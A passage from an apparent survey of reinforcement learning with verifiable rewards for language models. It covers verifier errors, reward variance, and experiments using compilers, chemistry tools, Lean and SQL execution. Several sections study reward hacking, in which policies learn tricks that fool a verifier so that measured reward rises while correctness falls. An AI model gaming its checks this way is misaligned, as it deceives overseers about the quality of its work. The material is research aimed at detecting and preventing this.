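| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 3.6 times |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 26 times |

$J$ is 0.88 in every row. In the earlier model with 90% step accuracy, 86% of this verifier's rewards would be correct at 20 steps, 19% at 50 steps and about 0.1% at 100 steps.

The last column shows how many more answers training needs for an equally clear update. Errors multiply the average update by $J$. If updates from right and wrong answers are about the same size, errors also multiply the variance by $\mu(1-\mu)/p(1-p)$, so the number of answers grows by

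$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{J^2\,p(1-p)}$$

This comes on top of the cost of rare success, which already raises the number of answers in proportion to $1/p$.

The slowdown from verifier errors depends on the change in the rewards' standard deviation as well as on $J$. *Rate or Fate?* leaves out this change in its rule of thumb, which puts the slowdown at $1/J$, so that a $J$ of 0.5 would double the computing needed. Under the equation for $dp/dt$, a model trained with a verifier whose $J$ is 0.88 learns at 89% of the speed it would with an exact verifier when 30% of its answers are right, but at only 19% when 0.1% are right.

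False positives also raise the number of answers needed far more than false negatives do when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, a verifier that wrongly rejects 12% of right answers, and makes no other errors, needs 1.14 times as many answers as an exact verifier. A verifier that wrongly accepts 12% of wrong answers has the same $J$ but needs about 15 times as many. The two figures swap when the policy is right 99% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives also did more harm at equal $J$ in code-generation experiments.

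False positives also add noise to groups that would otherwise have no effect on training. With an exact verifier and a 0.1% success rate, all answers get the same reward in more than 99% of groups of eight. With a 2% false positive rate, about 16% of groups contain a rewarded answer, although only 0.8% contain a right one. A lone rewarded answer gets the same large advantage whether it is right or wrong.

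### Why random errors average out and others may not

Even if only 4% of rewards go to right answers, training still improves the policy on average when the errors are random, because the false positives are spread thinly across a huge number of different wrong answers. At a 0.1% success rate, the average reward is about 0.021. Any particular wrong answer receives 0.020 on average, slightly below the overall average, while a right answer receives 0.9, more than 40 times as much. Over enough samples, training therefore shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones.

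This depends on a strict meaning of "random". In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

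A program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer doesn't make random errors in this sense. Its errors may still act like random ones if they follow no pattern the policy can learn.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to a prompt are right, 2% are wrong but use a trick that always fools the verifier, and 97% are wrong in ways that the verifier catches. The verifier accepts every right answer and about 2% of wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.98. If training raises the probability of all accepted answers in proportion until the policy produces nothing else, the policy ends up right a third of the time and using the trick two thirds of the time. The verifier now accepts every wrong answer the policy gives, so the false positive rate has risen from 2% to 100% and $J$ has fallen to zero. If the verifier had instead accepted wrong answers at random 2% of the time, the mean-field analysis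 would predict a success rate approaching 100%.

$J$ was measured accurately before training, but on answers that the policy no longer gives. Rad and colleagues allow for this by noting that the error rates may drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

Whether a trick merely stalls the policy or ruins it depends on what else comes with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from an exact verifier. If 20% of all answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 40% of the answers containing the trigger are right, the conditional advantage is

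$$0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = +0.5$$

If only 5% of them are right, it is about −0.38. In the positive case, the policy can learn the trigger along with good reasoning, and progress tends to stop when almost every answer earns a reward. In the negative case, rewarding the trigger also rewards worse reasoning, and training can collapse if the trigger was already common.

Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the policy can still earn reward by giving correct answers in another. But if the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, even correct ones, the policy can't learn that topic from the reward.

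### When reward rises and correctness falls

Gupta and Joshi point out that no equivalent of the mean-field analysis exists for exploitable errors under GRPO. The closest theory, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), describes plain gradient training. It assumes a fixed verifier with no false negatives and replaces the noisy steps of real training with gradient flow, a smooth path that always moves in the direction that raises average reward fastest.

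Let $v$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and let $h$ be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy is then right with probability $v(1-h)$. As reward rises, correctness falls whenever

$$v\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dv}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so the policy is right 28% of the time. If acceptance rises by 1 percentage point and the wrong share of accepted answers rises by 2 points, correctness gains about 0.7 points and loses about 0.8, so the policy becomes slightly worse even though its measured reward has increased.

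Moya and colleagues also showed that the hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions of change in the model's parameters that make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively.

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with $h$, so hacking can reinforce itself because the more hacks the policy produces, the more they shape the next update. The first term, called leakage, can have either sign. For example, a set of tests might cover only small inputs. If learning to handle small inputs raises the probability of memorized outputs faster than that of general programs, leakage is positive and hacking spreads. If it raises the probability of general programs faster, leakage is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

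In a simple simulation, the result depended strongly on the initial hacked share. When it started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The researchers also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. This setup strongly favored hacking, because the model had already been trained on examples of hacking and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits.

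Moya and colleagues also proved that training logs alone can't show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. If the verifier gives the same rewards when all accepted answers are right as when some are wrong, training proceeds the same way and produces the same logs. An alarm based only on those logs therefore goes off equally often in both cases.

The proof applies only when the verifier is the sole source of information about correctness. A person who reads a sample of accepted answers provides another source. On the digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to adjust the updates raised correctness to 95.2%.

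### The same wrong answer on many prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how this affects a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on the rest.

In a simplified version, the policy passes the verifier at the same rate $V$ on every prompt and gives this wrong answer equally often on each. The verifier accepts it on a fraction $u$ of prompts. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer's advantage is $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where the verifier rejects it. Its average over all prompts is

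$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

So updates from the whole set of prompts make the wrong answer more likely if $u$ is greater than $V$, and less likely otherwise. For example, a trick that works on 30% of prompts becomes more likely while the pass rate is 10%, and less likely once the pass rate exceeds 30%. Hard tasks are therefore riskier in this model, because when the pass rate is low, even a trick that works on fairly few prompts can spread.

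The result doesn't include the verifier's overall false positive rate. The full version weights prompts according to how likely the policy is to give the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on one prompt affects another.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. They held the false positive rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and rose to 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted for all of them. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the difference.

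Individual runs varied widely around the 16% average, and even single-problem loopholes grew at high learning rates. The researchers had also introduced the wrong answers during earlier training, so the experiment shows how loopholes spread but not how a policy finds them.

They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and so would look equally good by error count. Removing the wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

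This might explain why some faulty verifiers do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that false positives from weak program tests did not increase during training in any of three model families. Li and colleagues suggest that the tests let through different wrong programs on different tasks, so no single trick worked on many tasks, but they haven't checked this.

### What counts as reward hacking

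Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. For a policy $\pi$, let $R(\pi)$ be its average measured reward and $R^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$R(\pi) < R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad R^*(\pi) > R^*(\pi')$$

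Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns, on average, a measured reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

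Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one is constant. This result matters for language models because they normally choose their tokens at random.

The theorem gives another way to separate random errors from exploitable ones. If random errors occur at the same rates on every prompt, then $R = a + J R^*$, so the measured reward ranks all policies correctly and is unhackable when $J$ is positive. A single reliable loophole makes the reward hackable, even if the policy rarely uses it at first, because a policy that always uses the loophole scores higher than one that is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives answers that the verifier rejects. Error rates that differ between prompts also make the reward hackable, since a policy could gain measured reward by improving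 where $J$ is high and getting worse where $J$ is low.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since training on a hackable reward may never find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the requirement as clearly too restrictive and calls for a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the resulting definition. A measured reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the measured reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, the reference policy would usually be the model before reinforcement learning.

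A training run can count as reward hacking under one definition but not the other. Suppose correctness climbs from 20% to 60% and then slips to 50% while reward keeps rising. The run meets the 2022 definition because the policy at 50% has a higher reward than the one at 60% but is less often correct. By the later standard it isn't hacking, since the final policy is still well above its starting point.

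### Accurate scores that barely differ

A model can learn slowly from a reward even when the reward has no errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the learned reward models used in RLHF. Researchers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives good answers 0.501 and bad ones 0.500 is perfectly accurate, but the gap is too small to change the policy much.

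Razin and colleagues measured the gaps with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

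They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. One altered version of that reward kept the ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but have low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

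GRPO avoids part of the problem by dividing by the standard deviation, which spreads out scores that are close together. This doesn't help when all the scores in a group are equal, as they usually are with an exact pass-or-fail check on a hard problem. Such a check is perfectly accurate, but at a success rate of $p$ its reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a 50% success rate to 0.001 at 0.1%. The variance depends on the policy as well as on the scorer, which is why Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one language model wasn't always the best for another.

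In the experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, training on learned reward models raised the true reward faster in the first few passes than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

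## Experiments with compilers, chemistry tools and algebra systems as reward sources

Each round of training in reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (RLSF) has four steps:

1. The policy writes a formal object, such as a C++ program, a molecule in chemical notation or an arithmetic expression.
2. A tool checks the object and returns a certificate, such as a compiler's list of errors.
3. A short script turns the certificate into a reward vector, with one number for each token.
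4. PPO uses those numbers to update the policy.

Jha and colleagues call the certificates "poly-sized", meaning that their length grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The tool can be any existing compiler or algebra system, because reinforcement learning uses only the tool's output and does not require gradients through it.

### From a compiler error to a score for every token

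Suppose a ten-line C++ program has ten tokens on each line. It should read some numbers and print their sum, but line 6 adds to an undeclared variable, `total`. The compiler reports an error on line 6, so RLSF gives the ten tokens on that line a score of 0 and the other 90 a score of 1.

Once a program compiles, RLSF runs it on test cases and adds the fraction it passes to every token's score. If the policy declares `total` and the program passes three of four tests, each token scores 1.75. The table compares these scores with a yes-or-no reward for compiling.

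| 100-token program | Yes-or-no reward | RLSF score per token | RLSF total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line fails to compile | 0 | 0 on that line, 1 elsewhere | 90 |
| Compiles, passes no tests | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Compiles, passes three of four | 1 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Compiles, passes all four | 1 | 2 | 200 |

PPO adds up the scores from each token onwards and compares the total with the value model's prediction. Suppose the value model expects one point for every remaining token. Tokens on lines 7 to 10 then earn exactly what it predicted, so the error on line 6 doesn't count against them. Tokens on lines 1 to 5 fall 10 points short, because the bad line still lies ahead of them. (PPO usually gives more weight to nearby surprises, which spares the earliest lines to some extent.)

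The compiler reports the line where it detects an error, which may not be where the error originates. Line 6 does what the task requires, but the program is missing a declaration that belongs near the top, among lines to which RLSF gives the full reward.

The reward is assigned to specific tokens for syntax, but for the program's behavior it is partial credit for the whole answer. A program that fails one test in four loses 0.25 on every token, including the tokens in parts that work.

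Giving points to every token also brings back the padding problem that potential-based shaping avoids. If PPO adds the scores without discounting, a correct 100-token program earns 200 points, while a 250-token program that compiles but fails every test earns 250. Higher test scores after training would show that padding hadn't become the main strategy, but the reward doesn't prevent that.

### Molecules with a syntax error or a missing group

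The chemistry experiments covered three tasks. In molecule generation, the model reads a description and writes a matching molecule. In forward synthesis, it predicts what a set of ingredients will produce. In retrosynthesis, it works backwards from a product to possible ingredients.

For molecule generation, Jha and colleagues used RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, to check each molecule's syntax and whether it contains any functional group (a cluster of atoms with a characteristic chemical behavior) that the description asks for. Tokens involved in a syntax error score 0, and the others score 1. If a requested functional group is missing, RLSF penalizes the entire molecule. A marker at the end of the answer scores 1 only if the whole answer is correct.

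Suppose the description specifies a carboxylic acid. In SMILES, a common notation for molecules, acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`. If the model writes `CC(=O)O)`, the extra bracket is a local error that a tool can locate. If it writes `CCO`, which is ethanol, the string is valid but the acid group is missing. No single token is wrong, so the penalty has to apply to all of them.

The Game of 24 has the same difficulty. In the failed attempt $8 \times (7 - 4)$, every operation is correct, but the expression is missing an 8. Tools can usually locate an error when the broken rule concerns a particular symbol, such as a bracket or an undeclared name. Locating the error is harder when the rule concerns the answer as a whole.

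Researchers score these tasks by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. The functional-group check is less strict and can't, for instance, distinguish acetic acid from propanoic acid, because both contain the required group. Exact match is too strict for retrosynthesis, where chemists can often make a product in several ways but the reference lists only one.

### Results on code, chemistry and the Game of 24

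Jha and colleagues trained CodeGemma-2b, a small code model from Google, to turn pseudo-code into C++. Pass@1, the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, was 9.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 12.8% with the yes-or-no reward and 28.8% with RLSF.

The large apparent advantage of dense rewards may partly reflect the different information in the two rewards. The yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while RLSF also included test results. A program with an empty main function compiles, so a policy could earn the full yes-or-no reward without attempting the task.

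The analysis of verifier errors shows how weak a reward for compiling can become. If 90% of a policy's programs compile and 12.8% are correct, the compiler accepts every correct program but also about 89% of the incorrect ones, so $J$ is only about 0.11. As the policy gets better at writing code that compiles, $J$ falls towards zero and the reward stops distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

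So some of the 16-point gap between the yes-or-no reward and RLSF probably comes from rewarding the right goal, and some from rewarding it in finer detail. A yes-or-no reward for passing all the tests would help separate these effects, because it would share RLSF's goal and differ only in how it assigns credit.

The Game of 24 gives a cleaner comparison because both rewards concern whether the expression solves the puzzle. Llama2-7b, a general-purpose model from Meta, solved 1 of 100 test games with the yes-or-no reward and 26 with RLSF. The 95% interval for the RLSF rate is wide, from about 18% to 35%, but the difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of games.

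The most likely explanation is that correct solutions are rare. Under the yes-or-no reward, a policy that solves 1% of games gets no reward on 99 of 100 attempts, while RLSF gives some credit to most attempts. But RLSF also assigns that credit to individual tokens, so the gain could come from more frequent credit, more precise placement, or both. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would have to compare RLSF with a version that adds up the same token scores and gives the total as a single reward at the end of the answer. In Fu and colleagues' model, pooled credit of this kind is enough to produce most of the gain on long tasks.

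Jha and colleagues report that RLSF also outperformed the traditional approaches on the three chemistry tasks, and that small models trained with it beat closed models orders of magnitude larger. The comparison with larger models shows that specialized training helps on a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence about the reward, because the larger models had no such training. The comparison with a yes-or-no reward on the same small model is more useful here, and in chemistry, as in the Game of 24, fewer things differ at once than in the code experiment.

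### The missing comparison with a learned reward model

The case for RLSF is that rewards are often sparse and reward models unsound, but the experiments in the 2024 paper by Jha and colleagues test only the problem of sparse rewards. Neither the tables nor the appendix includes a policy trained with a learned reward model, so the results can't show that symbolic tools beat such models on these tasks, though that is a reasonable expectation when a program can check the rule exactly.

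Sakharova et al. (2025) provide a small piece of evidence on learned rewards for code. They combined the two approaches by using symbolic execution, which analyzes a program with symbols standing in for its inputs, to build better training data for a reward model. Their reward models estimated code quality significantly better than CodeRL, an earlier method that uses a learned critic, but the code generators trained with these rewards performed only about as well as CodeRL's. Razin and colleagues found something similar in RLHF, where training with a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better language model.

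The models in the RLSF experiments are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. A result from a model that solves 1% of games doesn't apply to one that solves most of them. Current models have the same difficulty with harder tasks.

### A graded score for a whole proof

Two of the RLSF researchers, Prithwish Jana and Vijay Ganesh, later worked on *AIProver*, a project on research-level mathematics. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to translate a written theorem and its proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They still used symbolic tools but no longer scored individual tokens.

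A file that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong theorem, just as a program that compiles may do the wrong thing. Within four attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote a file that Lean accepted for 89.4% of 771 problems with no public Lean version, but only 23.0% had a complete proof of the right theorem. A yes-or-no reward based only on whether Lean accepts the file would therefore reinforce many failures.

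The AIProver reward compares the theorem in the model's file with a reference version. Automated tactics try to prove in Lean that each theorem implies the other. If both proofs succeed, the theorems match. If only one does, the model's theorem is too weak or too strong, and it gets half credit. The check doesn't accept false matches, but it can miss a true one when the tactics fail to find a proof that exists.

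An episode that produces no file earns 0. Otherwise the reward depends on how far the file got:

| Lean file | Wrong theorem | Too weak or too strong | Right theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean rejects it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accepted, but the proof has gaps | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Accepted, with a complete proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

An unfinished proof of the right theorem receives a higher reward than a correct proof of the wrong one. The last 0.10 of the reward depends on how close the proof's length is to that of the reference.

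Jana and colleagues trained with GRPO. Suppose eight attempts all fail. Lean rejects three of them, three more state the wrong theorem with an unfinished proof, and two state the right theorem with an unfinished proof. Under a yes-or-no reward for a correct, complete proof, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing. Under the graded reward the average is 0.20, and the advantages are:

- −0.15 for each of the three rejected files
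- −0.05 for each of the three with the wrong theorem
- +0.30 for each of the two with the right theorem

These are plain differences from the average. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because most groups had little spread and dividing by a small number would have amplified noise.

The policy learns only from a single graded reward for the whole episode, which may include many rounds of reasoning and tool use, and every token the model wrote shares the same advantage. A separate coding agent reads Lean's detailed error messages, looks for recurring failures and rewrites the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools.

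The starting model was Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters. In its initial harness, it solved 15.7% of the problems within four attempts. Rewriting the harness raised this to 22.6%, and the full system, which also trained the model, reached 36.7%. For the final score, the researchers used two language models to judge whether the theorem was right, so the gain wasn't measured with the equivalence check that supplied the reward.

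The last step added 14 percentage points, but it combined reinforcement learning with more rounds of harness rewriting and a form of supervised training that teaches the model to represent a written theorem and its Lean version similarly. In a test without tools, that supervised training raised the share of accepted files from 18.4% to 29.3% but lowered the share of complete, correct proofs from 3.0% to 1.4%. It probably didn't produce the gain on its own, though the researchers consider it a useful starting point for what followed. It is still unknown how much the graded reward contributed compared with a yes-or-no reward for the same goal.

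Even strong systems get no reward on many of this benchmark's problems. Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 41.9% of the problems within four attempts. With AIProver as a specialist assistant, it solved 79.8%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an earlier open model built for Lean proofs, solved 0.1%.

### Database queries with and without partial credit

Text-to-SQL is better suited to comparing simple and detailed rewards because several teams have trained similar models on the same data. The model reads a question and a description of a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. To check an answer, a program runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results.

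In 2025 two teams chose opposite rewards. *Reasoning-SQL* (2025) treated sparsity as the problem and gave partial credit. *Reward Blindness* (2026), a later analysis of SQL rewards, describes that reward as a weighted sum of five scores:

- whether the query returns the right result
- whether it uses the right tables and columns
- how many short sequences of tokens it shares with the reference
- whether its syntax is valid
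- how a language model rates it

Only the first score directly measures whether the query meets the goal. A query for customers *over* 30 shares nearly all its text with one for customers *under* 30, while a correct query in a different style may share little text with the reference.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argued that such mixtures encourage reward hacking. Their reward was 1 for a query that returned exactly the right result, 0.1 for one that merely ran, and 0 for anything else. The 0.1 is partial credit, although they describe the reward as based solely on execution correctness. In GRPO, this partial credit can matter more than its size suggests.

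Suppose four queries in a group of eight run, but none is right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so each query that runs gets an advantage of +1 and each broken one gets −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 0.1 reward for running has the same effect here as a reward of 1 would. If one of the four queries that run is right, the average rises to about 0.16, the right query gets about +2.6, and the three that merely run get about −0.2. The small bonus therefore reinforces SQL that merely runs only when the group contains no right answer. If all eight queries run and none is right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

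Yao and colleagues then compared the two approaches by training the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with each one on questions from the BIRD benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on BIRD and on two versions of an older benchmark, Spider.

| Method | BIRD development set | Spider test set | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-SQL (partial rewards) | 64.21 | 81.43 | 73.03 |
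| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 (simple reward) | 66.49 | 87.20 | 75.10 |

The simple reward scored higher on all three benchmarks, but this isn't a controlled test of the reward. The two teams filtered their training data differently, and Yao and colleagues took the Reasoning-SQL scores from its paper, where the model may have had extra help in choosing tables and columns. If one treats the two scores on each benchmark as independent samples, the gaps on BIRD and Spider-DK could also be due to chance, and only the gap on the Spider test set is clearly larger than chance would explain.

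In the same project, other choices affected scores as much as the reward appeared to. A better prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD from 67.9% to 70.5%, a gain of 2.6 points, compared with the 2.3-point difference between the two methods. Adding synthetic training questions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.9% to 64.6%, but keeping only those that an earlier model could sometimes answer raised it to 66.5%.

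Some of that filtering made the reward more accurate. Yao and colleagues found that many reference queries in BIRD and Spider returned nothing. When the reference result is empty, any wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct. Removing these questions, along with those whose queries took more than five seconds to run, cut about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

The team also tried more detailed rewards in its own setup. It reports that none improved results significantly and that they led to "lazy" behavior, in which models settled for easy short-term rewards. The table above lacks this direct comparison, but the paper gives no figures for it.

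### Changing only the reward

Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Think2SQL*, training the same model with each kind of reward. The plain reward gave credit to a query only if its result matched the reference row by row. The detailed reward averaged three scores: the fraction of returned columns that belonged in the answer, the fraction of required columns that were returned, and how close the number of rows was to the right number.

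One of their examples is a query that returns an unrequested surname and leaves out a filter, so it returns too many rows. It scores 0.5 for its columns, 1 for covering what was required and 0.4 for the number of rows, which averages 0.63. The plain reward gives it 0. These three scores come from running the query rather than comparing its text with a reference query, so a correct answer in an unusual style still gets full marks. Both versions of the reward also included bonuses for correct formatting, worth 15% of the total.

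A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model initially scored 38.2% on the BIRD development set. Training raised its score to 48.5% with the plain reward and 50.0% with partial credit. When the model first had supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, it reached 48.2% with either reward.

The plain reward produced nearly nine tenths of the improvement in this comparison, although Papicchio and colleagues call partial credit crucial. Partial credit added the remaining 1.5 points, or about 23 of 1,530 questions, in training runs with a single random seed. That is weak evidence for a small benefit, and the benefit disappeared after supervised fine-tuning.

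Differences between whole training setups were much larger. Yao and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.9% on BIRD with their nearly plain reward, compared with 56.1% for Think2SQL, which trained the same base model with partial credit. Within Think2SQL's own experiments, however, partial credit did slightly better than a plain reward. Data, prompts and other training details must account for much of the gap between the two systems, so a ranking of published systems is weak evidence of which reward is better.

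*Progress-SQL* (2026) still describes the yes-or-no check on query results as highly sparse. The reward does come only after the whole query is written, but it is not as rare as "highly sparse" suggests, because these models often succeed before reinforcement learning begins. If a model had a 38% chance on every question, all 16 answers in a group would fail less than once in 2,000 groups. At the 1% success rate of Llama2-7b in the Game of 24, all 16 would fail 85% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so some groups of queries still fail completely, but the difference in success rates helps to explain why partial credit made a 25-point difference in the Game of 24 and at most a small one in SQL.

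Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in a revised version of *Think2SQL* that the effect of denser rewards depends on the model's capacity and on how the algorithm scales advantages. Models trained with simple checks have remained competitive at the top of the BIRD benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter Arctic model led it in 2025 with 71.8% on the test set, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, lists a Databricks model trained with verifiable rewards at 73.56%.

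## Experiments with step-by-step checks by logic solvers and proof assistants

A compiler can find a line that breaks a rule, but it can't tell whether a correct line brings the program closer to its goal. Logic solvers can check reasoning more deeply, because they can determine whether a conclusion follows from given facts. Z3, a widely used solver, searches for values that make every formula in a set true. As *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes, Z3 can list such values when they exist. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is incomplete, and an error if it can't read the input.

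To test a deduction, a program gives Z3 the known facts and the negation of the deduction. If they can't all be true together, the deduction follows from the facts.

### Four labels for a deduction

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used these tests to reward a model's reasoning on logic puzzles. In their method, SPRING, the model writes each step once in English and once as a formula, and the solver labels the formula:

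- **Valid:** it follows from the clues and the general rules of the puzzle, and is consistent with them.
- **Tautological:** it follows from the general rules alone.
- **Novel:** it is valid, does not restate a clue, and does not follow from the general rules and the earlier accepted steps.
- **Contradictory:** it conflicts with the clues, the general rules or the earlier accepted steps.

One of their examples has three houses in a row. Each house has one person (Alice, Bob or Carol), one pet (cat, dog or fish) and one drink (tea, coffee or juice), and nothing appears twice. There are six clues:

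1. The cat owner is Alice's next-door neighbor on the right.
2. Bob's house is the one with tea.
3. Tea is the drink in house 2.
4. The fish belongs to Carol.
5. Whoever has the dog also has coffee.
6. Bob's drink isn't coffee.

Suppose the model has deduced from clues 2 and 3 that Bob lives in house 2. The table shows how Z3 would label four possible next steps.

| Next step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
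| Alice does not live in house 3 | Novel | Clue 1 requires a house to her right |
| Alice does not live in house 2 | Valid, but not novel | Bob already lives there |
| Alice lives in house 1, 2 or 3 | Tautological | True in every puzzle with three houses |
| Bob drinks coffee | Contradictory | Clue 6 rules it out |

Novelty is a reasonable measure of progress here because the puzzle is finite. The general rules allow $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ arrangements, and every novel step rules out at least one remaining arrangement. Placing Bob in house 2 leaves 72, and keeping Alice out of house 3 leaves 36. Four more deductions (Bob owns the cat, Alice owns the dog, Alice drinks coffee, Carol drinks juice) reduce the number to 12, 6, 2 and then 1.

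The label also depends on how the model divides its reasoning into steps. Once the model has placed Bob and ruled out house 3 for Alice, the conclusion that Alice lives in house 1 isn't novel, because it follows from those two steps. If the model had concluded this right after placing Bob, without first ruling out house 3, the conclusion would have been novel.

### From labels to one score

SPRING combines the labels with a check of the final answer. Let $r_{\text{acc}}$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $s$ be 1 if the model's formal version of the clues has exactly one solution, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

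$$R = r_{\text{base}} + s\,(0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}})\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

where

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.60\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}}$$

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

The two small terms in $r_{\text{base}}$ reward output that a program can read and that alternates English with formulas. The terms in $r_{\text{proc}}$ measure how much of the reasoning is novel, whether it agrees with the final answer, and how often it contains contradictions.

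If every term lies between 0 and 1, a right answer can score up to 1.55 and a wrong one up to 0.60. A right answer in the correct format scores at least 0.70, even if its reasoning is full of contradictions, so the policy can't outscore such an answer by padding a wrong one, which was possible with RLSF's token scores.

The process terms matter most when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose one wrong answer has a novelty score of 0.8, agrees with its conclusion and contains no contradictions. Its reward is $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.56$. A second wrong answer has a novelty score of 0.2, disagrees with its conclusion and has a contradiction score of 0.5, so its reward is about 0.25. A final-answer check would score them equally, but SPRING's reward lets GRPO favor the first.

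SPRING gives each answer a single total score, so a novel deduction and a contradiction in the same answer get equal credit. The experiment therefore tests whether richer scoring helps, but not whether token-level credit helps.

### Results on three kinds of puzzle

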